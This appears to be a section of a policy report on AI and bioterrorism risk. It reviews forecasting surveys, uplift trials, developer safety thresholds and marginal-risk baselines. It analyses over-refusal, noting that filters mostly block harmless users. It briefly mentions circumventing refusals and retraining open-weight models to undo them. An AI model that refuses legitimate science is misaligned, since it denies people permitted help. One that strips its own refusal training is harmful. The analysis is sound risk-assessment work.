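*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) replaces invented numbers with estimates for one kind of attack, in which a single person or a very small group causes an epidemic with an engineered virus. It draws on historical cases, expert interviews, a forecasting survey and comparable events in other fields to estimate how many people could make a virus, how many of them would try in a given year, how often an attack would cause an epidemic, and how many people would die.

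He then asked what would happen if AI passed two thresholds. One is that a randomised trial finds AI enabling an extra 10% of people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics to make a virus as complex as influenza. The other is that a panel of experts judges attack plans written with AI's help to be satisfactory. These are some of his estimates before and after:

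| Group | People | Could make a virus in a laboratory | Would try in a year, per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctorates in laboratory biology | 150,000 | 20% → 40% | 0.3 → 0.3 |
| Bachelor's degrees in science and related subjects | 20 million | 1% → 11% | 0.03 → 0.06 |
| Others | 200 million | 0.1% → 1% | 0.01 → 0.02 |

The number of people with a bachelor's degree who could make a virus would rise from 200,000 to 2.2 million. Since each would also be twice as likely to try, the expected number of capable people in this group who try would increase 22-fold. Among people with doctorates, that number would only double. Sandberg and Nelson's model predicts this shift towards weaker attackers when a chain of steps becomes easier.

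Righetti's central estimate of the yearly chance of such an epidemic rises from 0.15% to 1.0%, and expected deaths per year rise from 2,000 to 14,000. Six subject experts and five "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate forecasting, reviewed the work, and their own median estimates rose from 0.1% to 0.6%.

Righetti's estimates are very uncertain, with 90% ranges of 0.02% to 1.4% before the thresholds and 0.15% to 13% after them. The top of the first range is higher than his central estimate for the second, so someone could accept his method and still believe that today's risk is higher than the risk he expects with much better AI. He acknowledges that any single assessment of this kind relies heavily on subjective judgement.

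Neither threshold is a score on a knowledge test. A rise in a model's WMDP score from 70% to 85% doesn't change Righetti's calculation until someone shows how many more people can do the work as a result. The closest evidence is Active Site's trial. Given its results, a true gain of ten percentage points on the core tasks would be surprising, at least for models from mid-2025. But most participants were undergraduates, and Righetti's threshold is for a harder virus.

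### What experts forecast in 2025

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), the largest survey on this subject, links a test score directly to a risk of disaster. In it, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000, and how that chance would change if AI acquired various abilities. More than half of the experts had experience in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and 78% had doctorates.

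The median expert put the chance at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI matched the best team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test by early 2026. The generalists gave similar answers.

Most participants did not expect that to happen until after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute, working with SecureBio, found that OpenAI's o3 had done it by April 2025, within months of the survey. The institute also thought models had probably met another condition, strong performance on long written questions about biological threats. The experts had underestimated how fast test scores would rise.

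This doesn't mean the risk was already 1.5%, because a forecast that depends on a condition is not an estimate of what the condition causes. People who expected this result in the 2030s may have assumed the model would also have many other abilities, such as guiding a beginner through months of laboratory work, and o3 may have reached the score without them.

Another survey question also suggests that the experts did not separate knowledge from practical ability very sharply. When they supposed that AI had enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza virus, their median estimate was 1.25%, slightly lower than the 1.5% for the test score. The difference may be noise, since these are medians from 46 people. But non-experts making a virus would be far more direct evidence of danger than correct answers to questions, so if the experts had treated the score as a weak sign of what novices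 could do, they should have given a much lower estimate for the score than for the virus.

The survey also asked how two safeguards would change the risk if half of non-experts could make influenza. With both in place, the median estimate fell from 1.25% to 0.4%. Under the first, AI companies would have measures to stop people from getting round their models' refusals and would not release the strongest models for public download. Under the second, the law would require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. Together, the safeguards would remove about nine-tenths of the increase in risk without removing any facts from the models. The first restricts who can get a model's help, and the second makes a separate step, buying synthetic DNA, harder.

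### A second survey, around the laboratory trial

Parry and colleagues, at the same institute, surveyed 77 people about Active Site's trial and also asked them for the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028, accidents included, that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. The median was again 0.3%, although the trial took place after o3 had met the condition that was expected to raise the risk to 1.5%. The new definition is also broader in at least one respect, because economic damage alone could qualify, which should have raised the estimate.

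The comparison is inexact because the two surveys drew on different samples, and some people in the second may not have known about o3's result or may have assumed that safeguards would work. But the simplest reading is that once a model had reached the high score, forecasters did not treat that as a fivefold increase in danger.

Sixty-five people answered again after learning that the language models had made no clear difference in the laboratory. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell to 0.2%. The change may have been small partly because the trial tested novices, who are only one possible source of an outbreak.

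Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters to imagine a repeat of the trial in which 25% of those with newer models finished, compared with 5% of those with only the web. Their median estimate of the risk rose to 0.7%, a little over twice the 0.3% they gave for no uplift. In a chain where every attacker was a novice like those in the trial, five times the success rate would mean five times the risk. The smaller rise would fit if about a third of the risk came from such novices and the rest came from sources that better help for novices would not affect, such as accidents, governments and trained scientists. The forecasters may not have reasoned this way, but the example shows how a large uplift for one group can lead to a smaller increase in overall risk.

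In the first round, a quarter of the 77 forecasters gave estimates of 0.005% or less and another quarter gave 1% or more, a 200-fold difference. The range was much narrower in the second round, but by then the forecasters had seen one another's forecasts and the trial's results, so their closer agreement may not mean that their estimates were more accurate.

### The case that the risk is still small

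Peppin and colleagues, thirteen researchers from universities, research institutes and the AI companies Cohere and Mistral, reviewed this evidence in December 2024 and found it too weak to support the popular concern. They argued that anyone who claims a language model raises the risk needs a sound account of how it would do so and a reliable way to test that account, and that researchers had neither.

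Peppin and colleagues reviewed four studies of access to information. Three were the classroom exercise by Soice and colleagues and the early trials by RAND and OpenAI. In the fourth, Anthropic reported "minor uplift" for its Claude 3 model but did not publish the sample size or full details of the method. Peppin and colleagues wrote that all the studies with a web comparison found a non-significant increase. This slightly overstates their own review, which listed the significance of Anthropic's result as unclear. They also cited a US government commission on biotechnology, which said in January 2024 that language models did not significantly increase the risk because they offered nothing beyond what was on the internet.

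Peppin and colleagues also argue that information usually matters early in an attack, and that nobody comes to harm until the attacker has made something dangerous and released it. That takes equipment, materials and laboratory training, which by some estimates only about 30,000 people in the world have. The team knew of no study that had measured how better access to information affected the later steps. They asked researchers to study every step of an attack before governments built rules around tests of biological knowledge, and to concentrate on AI models built for biology instead of on every general-purpose model.

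Peppin and colleagues had doubts about those specialised models too. AlphaFold, for instance, predicts the shapes of proteins, but researchers who tried to use its predictions to design drugs often did better with shapes measured in experiments. The group took such failures as a sign that the danger from these tools was limited for now.

The first half of their case is weaker now, because it rests mainly on models from 2023 and early 2024, and trials with later models found large gains on written work. The second half is better supported, because novices with newer models still had great trouble in the laboratory. The figure of 30,000 people is open to dispute. Righetti's estimates imply that more than 400,000 people could make a virus in a laboratory without better AI, most of them without a doctorate in the subject, although he may be counting people who would have trouble getting materials.

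If nobody has measured how information affects the later steps, its effect is uncertain, and we can't conclude that it is small. Difficulty at those steps keeps the overall chance of harm low, but it doesn't limit the factor by which a model could multiply that chance.

In September 2026, Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford University who has written a report on biosecurity, still thought that models such as Claude had not radically changed the level of danger and that their net effect on the present risk was fairly small, according to the Greek news site enikos.gr's account of a *New York Times* analysis. He thought that might change as developers improved models designed for biological research. According to the analysis, the greater danger comes from models trained directly on DNA, cells and genomes, which can produce genetic sequences that don't exist in nature. If that is right,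 a test of textbook facts misses the greater danger, because knowing those facts is weak evidence that a model can design something new.

MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026), a Japanese-edition article about AI and biological weapons, reports that quite a few other scientists accept that there is a danger but think current measures are enough to deal with it. This fits the 2025 forecasts, in which good safeguards brought the risk almost back to its original level, if those safeguards are actually in place.

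### Estimating what has hardly ever happened

Forecasters usually begin with a base rate, which is how often something has happened before, as when an insurer counts past house fires. There are almost no past cases of epidemics deliberately caused with an engineered virus, so every estimate of that risk rests on judgement. Experts can build similar models and reach opposite conclusions, as Righetti notes of two well-known estimates of the risk of nuclear terrorism.

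The agreement between his figures and his reviewers' is weaker support than it looks, because the reviewers were reviewing his report and estimating the same quantities. The Forecasting Research Institute also helped run that survey, so its own studies are not entirely independent evidence. People who read the same papers and go to the same workshops can make the same mistakes.

A good forecasting record may make someone's estimate slightly more reliable. In the second survey, the 15 people who had best predicted the trial's results put the risk of an outbreak at 0.18% before seeing those results and 0.10% after. But they had shown skill at predicting how novices would do in a laboratory over eight weeks, which is a different skill from predicting a disaster.

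It will take a long time to see who was right. If the yearly risk is 0.3%, there is a 97% chance of no such epidemic in ten years. If it is 1.5%, the chance is still 86%, so ten years without one would be only weak evidence for the lower figure.

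## How evaluators should weigh uplift against the value of a test

A developer has to decide whether to release a model, and with which safeguards, long before anyone can know which forecasts of disaster are right. When making that decision, the developer usually has test scores and may have little other evidence. A score can't establish uplift, but it can help an evaluator decide which models need closer study.

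### What a cheap test is good for

A computer can put a fixed set of questions to each new model and mark thousands of answers without an expert. Trials with people, such as Active Site's eight weeks of laboratory work, are much slower. According to Ho and Berg, fixed question sets are also the only biological evaluations whose results are easy to compare across years and developers.

For many models, outsiders have had no better evidence than scores on tests like WMDP. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute credited only one of seven companies, Anthropic, with a human uplift trial, apparently not counting the one OpenAI had run with GPT-4. A month earlier, Ho and Berg had found no public information on whether xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek had tested their models for biological risk. Anyone with access to one of those models can run WMDP on it and learn at least whether it is far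 behind the leading models.

Ho and Berg also found that tests of this kind made up about 40% of the biological risk evaluations in Anthropic's reports, 50% in OpenAI's and 80% in Google DeepMind's. They counted every set of fixed questions that a computer marks, so some of the tests measure skills such as working with genetic sequences as well as recall. The count doesn't show how much weight each company gave the results.

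Developers still use such tests in 2026, but how much they rely on them depends on the model. Anthropic (2026) assessed the chemical and biological abilities of Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model released in October, with automated tests alone because more capable models already existed. For Claude Opus 5.5, then its leading model, it also used red-teaming, in which experts try to get harmful help from a model and judge what they receive. WMDP still appears in 2026 reports on Beam and on Meta's Code World Model. OpenAI's tests for GPT-6.2 include simulated laboratory work and predictions about unpublished experiments.

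### Six steps for showing marginal risk

Kapoor and colleagues designed their 2024 framework for open-weight models, but its steps suit any model. Someone applying it to biological attacks would do the following:

1. Name the threat, including who the attacker is, what resources they have and how they would use the model.
2. Estimate the risk that already exists without the model.
3. Describe existing defences, such as checks on orders for synthetic DNA.
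4. Look for evidence that the model adds to the risk despite those defences.
5. Work out how easily people could defend against the added risk, perhaps with the help of AI.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

A knowledge test helps only with the fourth step, and evaluators still need to compare its results with what the attacker could learn without the model.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of different kinds of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. The study by Gopal and colleagues, in which people used Llama 2 to plan how to obtain a virus, left out four steps, including assessing the existing risk and providing evidence of marginal risk. Kapoor and colleagues stressed that an incomplete study isn't necessarily flawed, but that it can't show an increased risk by itself.

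The framework doesn't always support the sceptics' view. Kapoor and colleagues found considerable marginal risk from open-weight models that make sexual images of real people without their consent, because these models let non-experts target a specific person. They judged the marginal risk from automated searches for software weaknesses to be low, but that judgement is now out of date. Anthropic's system card (a developer's published report on a model) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 describes Mythos 5 as the company's most capable model yet on cybersecurity tasks, including developing ways to exploit such weaknesses. Evaluators therefore need to reassess marginal risk as models improve.

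Kapoor and colleagues acknowledged that their framework cannot weigh a model's benefits against its risks, so it can't determine whether a model should be released. It also covers only dangers that people have already identified.

Later work has made the second step more exact. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) first estimates every number in an attack scenario as if language models didn't exist, using historical rates and case studies, then estimates what a model would change. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating the increase in absolute terms, since a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

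Companies have adopted the idea of marginal risk more readily than the full set of steps for assessing it. Several now compare their models with their rivals'. Kapoor and colleagues' definition allows this because it names closed models as one possible baseline.

### Screening first, experts second

*Benchmark Early and Red Team Often* (Barrett and colleagues, 2024) proposes combining cheap public tests with more expensive private evaluations by experts. The writers of public tests have to leave out sensitive details, which experts working in private can include. Researchers would first put a range of models through both kinds of evaluation and check whether the results agree. If they do, developers could run the public test often while building a model and call in the experts when the model scores high.

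Suppose a developer has 20 versions of a model, and for each version a test costs $1,000 and red-teaming by experts costs $200,000. Red-teaming every version would cost $4 million. If the developer tests them all and red-teams only the three that score high, the total is $620,000. But if the test is saturated, all 20 versions score high and the developer spends $4.02 million. Testing first therefore requires a supply of harder tests, and it saves the most money when few models are near the danger level.

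Anthropic's practice resembles this plan, although the company decides which models need human testing mainly by their general capability. The *Claude 4.1 System Card*, from August 2025, explains that Anthropic's policy required no new tests because the model was not "notably more capable" than the one before. The company ran automated tests anyway to track progress. It treated Haiku 5.5 similarly in 2026. Haiku 5.5 did better than two of Anthropic's larger models on one part of a test about RNA sequences. That result might have been a reason to call in experts under Barrett and colleagues' plan, but Anthropic discounted it because the model struggled to use its predictions to design new sequences.

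The first stage of the plan, checking whether cheap tests predict what experts find, has had less attention than the second. The nearest evidence comes from a study without human attackers, in which Jin and colleagues found a weak to moderate correlation between models' knowledge and how usable their harmful content was. If test scores agree poorly with expert judgement, a developer who screens with them could miss a dangerous model. The screen is safest when even a low score sends a model to experts, so that few dangerous models escape review, although experts will also see many harmless ones.

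### Three decisions without proof

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of stricter protections for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make weapons capable of causing mass casualties. Anthropic called the step precautionary. It had not concluded that the model was that dangerous, but wrote that "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible" (quoted in Ho and Berg).

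Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for the model covers ten kinds of biological evaluation, including knowledge questions, virology tasks, red-teaming and the trial in which people planned how to acquire a biological weapon. That trial probably mattered most, because it directly measured how much the model helped people. The uplift ratio was 2.53, well below the level of five that Anthropic had set as a sign of significant additional risk.

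Ho and Berg found this threshold hard to interpret. Five times the web-only score of 25% is 125%, which is impossible if the maximum is 100%, and Anthropic had published neither the marking scheme nor the range of possible scores. Ho and Berg still thought the precaution largely justified, because the evidence left real uplift plausible. Part of that evidence was that models now scored too high on most of the knowledge tests for the results to be reassuring.

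OpenAI made a similar choice in July 2025, when it launched ChatGPT agent, a model that could browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. It treated the model as "High" in biology and chemistry, its level for models that could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model could do this, so its decision, like Anthropic's, was based on uncertainty rather than a demonstrated gain. A month earlier, about half of OpenAI's published biological evaluations were automated tests, so test scores may have counted for more than they did at Anthropic.

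When Anthropic released Opus 5.5 in September 2026, it was using two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers significantly helping someone with a basic technical background make known weapons, and CB-2 covers the development of new ones. Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

The two judgements rest on different evidence. For CB-1, Anthropic reasoned that Opus 5.5 was broadly as capable as earlier models that it had conservatively put in the same category. Earlier that month, Anthropic had written about Claude Mythos 5.1 that it was hard to say with full confidence whether any model passed this threshold. Sixteen months after first taking the precaution, Anthropic was in effect extending it to each new model. This is sensible while the question is open, but putting another model in the category doesn't add to the evidence that the danger is real.

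The evidence for CB-2 came from red-teaming, in which experts found that Opus 5.5 struggled to produce new ideas and sometimes misrepresented research because it had relied on papers' abstracts. It also made scientific errors that users without expertise in the subject failed to notice. A test of recall would not clearly reveal any of these weaknesses, because a model could memorise every published fact and still have all of them.

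But expert judgement has problems too. Anthropic assessed Mythos 5.1 in much the same way, and in *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, outside reviewers agreed that the model probably fell short of CB-2. But they objected that the finding might depend on fewer than ten experts, only three of them for chemical weapons, and that Anthropic had disclosed no independent check of it. They wanted new automated tests as well as more experts, because careful human judgement may be too slow for future releases. Someone who dismisses every automated test would have to rely on these small groups alone.

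### When the baseline moves

A new model may add almost nothing if search engines and rival models can answer the same questions, even when attackers with AI are far more capable than they were a few years ago. For example, suppose 5% of novices can complete a dangerous task with the web alone, and five companies in turn release models that raise the rate to 7%, 9%, 11%, 13% and 15%. If every company accepts an increase of up to three percentage points over the best model already available, all five releases pass, even though together they triple the success rate.

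This is the "boiling frog" problem, and several reviews found the conditions for it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that most established safety-critical industries judge risk against a stable baseline, while AI developers use many different ones. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates comparison with a world without modern AI, such as one with only 2023 technology, from comparison with the riskiest models already available. Developers were inconsistent in their policies about which comparison they meant.

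*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of thirteen organisations referred to their competitors' models in their safety policies. Microsoft, for example, considers what a model adds to the open-weight models people can already download. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises this approach for making Microsoft's assessment depend on how much risk other companies tolerate.

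OpenAI's policy allowed it to relax its safeguards if a rival released a similarly capable model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to do this only if it would not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to announce the change and to stay more protective than the rival. An earlier version of Anthropic's policy had a similar clause.

A good argument for such clauses is that if an attacker can already download an equally useful model, blocking the same help elsewhere may inconvenience honest users and protect nobody. But Williams and colleagues point out that the company would first have to establish that the rival's model was as capable and less well protected, although developers have trouble measuring even their own models. They also doubt that a regulator would let an airline cut safety measures because a competitor had more passenger deaths. And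 an attacker might combine two models with different strengths, so a second unprotected model could add to the risk from the first.

Marginal risk can be small even when disaster is nearly certain. Suppose three developers each have an independent 80% chance of causing a catastrophe, an example adapted from the discussion of *Marginal risk is BS*, a forum post attacking the concept. The chance that at least one of them causes a catastrophe is 99.2%. If one developer stops, the chance falls only to 96%, so each developer could say that it contributed about three percentage points.

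Evaluators should report uplift against both a fixed baseline and a current one. A fixed baseline, such as what people could do with the web in 2023, shows how far the danger has grown, which a regulator needs to know to judge whether the total has become intolerable. A current baseline shows how much one release would change the danger, which a developer needs to know to judge whether withholding a model would achieve anything. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues against using every available model as the baseline, because some poorly protected ones can already cause significant harm.

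Comparing a new model with the same company's older ones carries a smaller risk of drift. In July 2026, Anthropic kept the existing protections for Claude Opus 5 after judging that its chemical and biological risk did not exceed that of Mythos 5. If each model must be no riskier than the last, risk can't build up as it could if each were allowed to be slightly riskier. But any mistake in assessing the older model carries over to the new one.

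### Waiting for proof

If developers wait for a trial to show uplift before adding safeguards, the model may already have been in use for a year. A trial is also unlikely to remove all doubt before a release. Ho and Berg note that laboratory trials can understate uplift because participants have less time and motivation than real attackers, or overstate it because the organisers provide the laboratory.

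Whether a developer should add safeguards before knowing if a model gives serious uplift depends on what the safeguards cost and how likely the uplift is. Suppose they cost $1 million a month, including the inconvenience to users, and would prevent an expected $50 million of harm a month if the model does give serious uplift. If there is a 10% chance that it does, waiting allows an expected $5 million of harm a month, and the developer should act. At a 1% chance, the expected harm is $500,000 a month, which is less than the safeguards cost. The break-even point is a 2% chance, so the developer can be justified in acting on evidence that falls far short of proof.

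Sceptics such as Peppin and colleagues can fairly reply that this reasoning works for almost any imagined danger if the harm is large enough. The 10% needs some evidence behind it, and a high score on easily searchable facts provides very little, because harmless models get high scores too. A precaution can also become permanent, as Anthropic's classification shows signs of doing. A developer could guard against this by saying in advance which results would lead it to relax a safeguard and which would lead it to add one.

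### Refusing people who mean no harm

Most people who ask about viruses, poisons or hacking have ordinary reasons. Opus 5.5's stricter biology safeguards restrict research abilities that Anthropic acknowledges could do good as well as harm. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5.5, a cheaper model that it judged less capable of helping with new weapons, without these extra restrictions. A biologist may therefore find the weaker model more useful for some legitimate work. Anthropic also offers trusted users Mythos 5.1, with safeguards meant to support the life sciences, through special programmes.

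Even an accurate filter will mostly block harmless people, because they greatly outnumber those planning harm. If 100 of a million biology questions come from people planning harm, a filter that catches 95% of those and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest will block 95 harmful questions and about 10,000 harmless ones. If the answers are on the first page of a web search, the people planning harm can still find them, so the developer has turned away thousands of students while preventing almost no harm.

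The balance improves if the filter covers only material that is hard to find. If 20,000 of the questions concern such material, 60 of them harmful, the same filter blocks 57 harmful questions and about 200 harmless ones. The other 40 people planning harm get answers they could have found anyway. The argument about free availability is most useful here, for identifying where refusing has the least benefit. It matters less where a model would also explain the material or correct the user's mistakes.

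Better training can reduce both kinds of error. Anthropic gave its small models 61 coding requests that broke its rules on cybersecurity and 61 that were sensitive but allowed. Haiku 5.5 refused 84.3% of the forbidden requests, up from 66.6% for Haiku 4.5, and it helped with 98.9% of the allowed ones, up from 88.7%. Anthropic ran these tests without the extra filters in its products, so the results don't show how many legitimate researchers the filters turn away. Companies that publish how often they stop harmful requests should publish that number too.

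### What publication gives away

A test question can inform an attacker even without its answer, because it shows what experts consider worth knowing. A large public collection would also gather those subjects in one place. Leaving out sensitive questions, as WMDP does, reduces this danger but makes a test less informative about uplift. Keeping the questions private avoids that trade-off and stops later models from memorising them.

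But secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to check a developer's claims. Ho and Berg accept that some details could help attackers, but they found that developers also left out harmless ones, such as the lowest and highest possible scores. They suggest that developers have an incentive to test or report too little, because a worrying result brings extra work and restrictions.

Developers can keep the questions private and still publish details that would help readers judge a result much better, such as how many people took part, what the comparison group could use, how the scale worked and how uncertain the result was. Independent evaluators could examine the questions in private and publish their conclusions. The reviewers of Mythos 5.1 asked for this kind of arrangement, in which an outside assessor sees all the non-public data, and cited SecureBio's assessment of an earlier Anthropic risk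 report as a model.

### What each result justifies

The same test result can justify different actions depending on how people will get the model. If a trial goes badly, a company that runs the model on its own servers can add a filter later, but a company that has released the weights, the parameters that people download, can't take them back.

For this reason, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, by Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, recommends lower danger thresholds for open-weight models. It also recommends testing what a skilled attacker could get from a model after retraining it, since training on a few harmful examples can undo its refusals. It proposes steps between full release and none. With GLM-5.3, for example, Z.AI first had vetted security partners test the model, then gave other users access through a monitored service, and released the weights last.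 Z.AI has an interest in presenting its own release favourably.

The table below is a synthesis of the evidence and arguments above, and not a rule that any company or government has adopted.

| Test result | Model that its developer runs and monitors | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Low score, with search and other tools available | Release with ordinary safeguards, and test again after any major change. | Release if the score stays low after experts have retrained the model to bring out dangerous abilities. |
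| High score on facts that a web search would find | Run harder tests. Add no refusals because of this score alone. | Run harder tests before release and compare with models people can already download. This score alone is no reason to withhold the weights. |
| High score on knowledge that is hard to find | Start red-teaming and a trial with people. Meanwhile, filter requests for this material and give vetted researchers access. | Hold back the weights until experts have tested a retrained version. Offer monitored access in the meantime. |
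| Clear gain over the web in a controlled trial | Match filters and monitoring to the size of the gain and the harm at stake. Limit the riskiest help to vetted users. | Withhold the weights unless the gain is small in absolute terms and the possible harm is limited. |

A "clear gain" should mean a large gain, not just a detectable one. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* defines a substantial increase in risk as one that is more than detectable, but the size of the gain a trial can detect depends on the number of participants. A trial of 50 people could easily miss a rise from 30% to 50%, while one with many thousands could detect a rise of two percentage points. The participants' task also matters. A gain on a written plan is weaker grounds for withholding a model than the same gain in a laboratory, because every plan might still fail when carried out.

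Results from different rows can conflict. For example, a model may score high on hard-to-find knowledge, while novices who use it in a trial do no better than novices with the web. The trial should then carry more weight, but only for people like its participants, and only as evidence against gains large enough for it to have detected. Active Site's result made a tripling of success at a typical task unlikely, but a doubling remained possible. A developer with a similar result could reasonably drop a safeguard meant for a very large effect on novices, but would still have no evidence about how much the model helps trained biologists.
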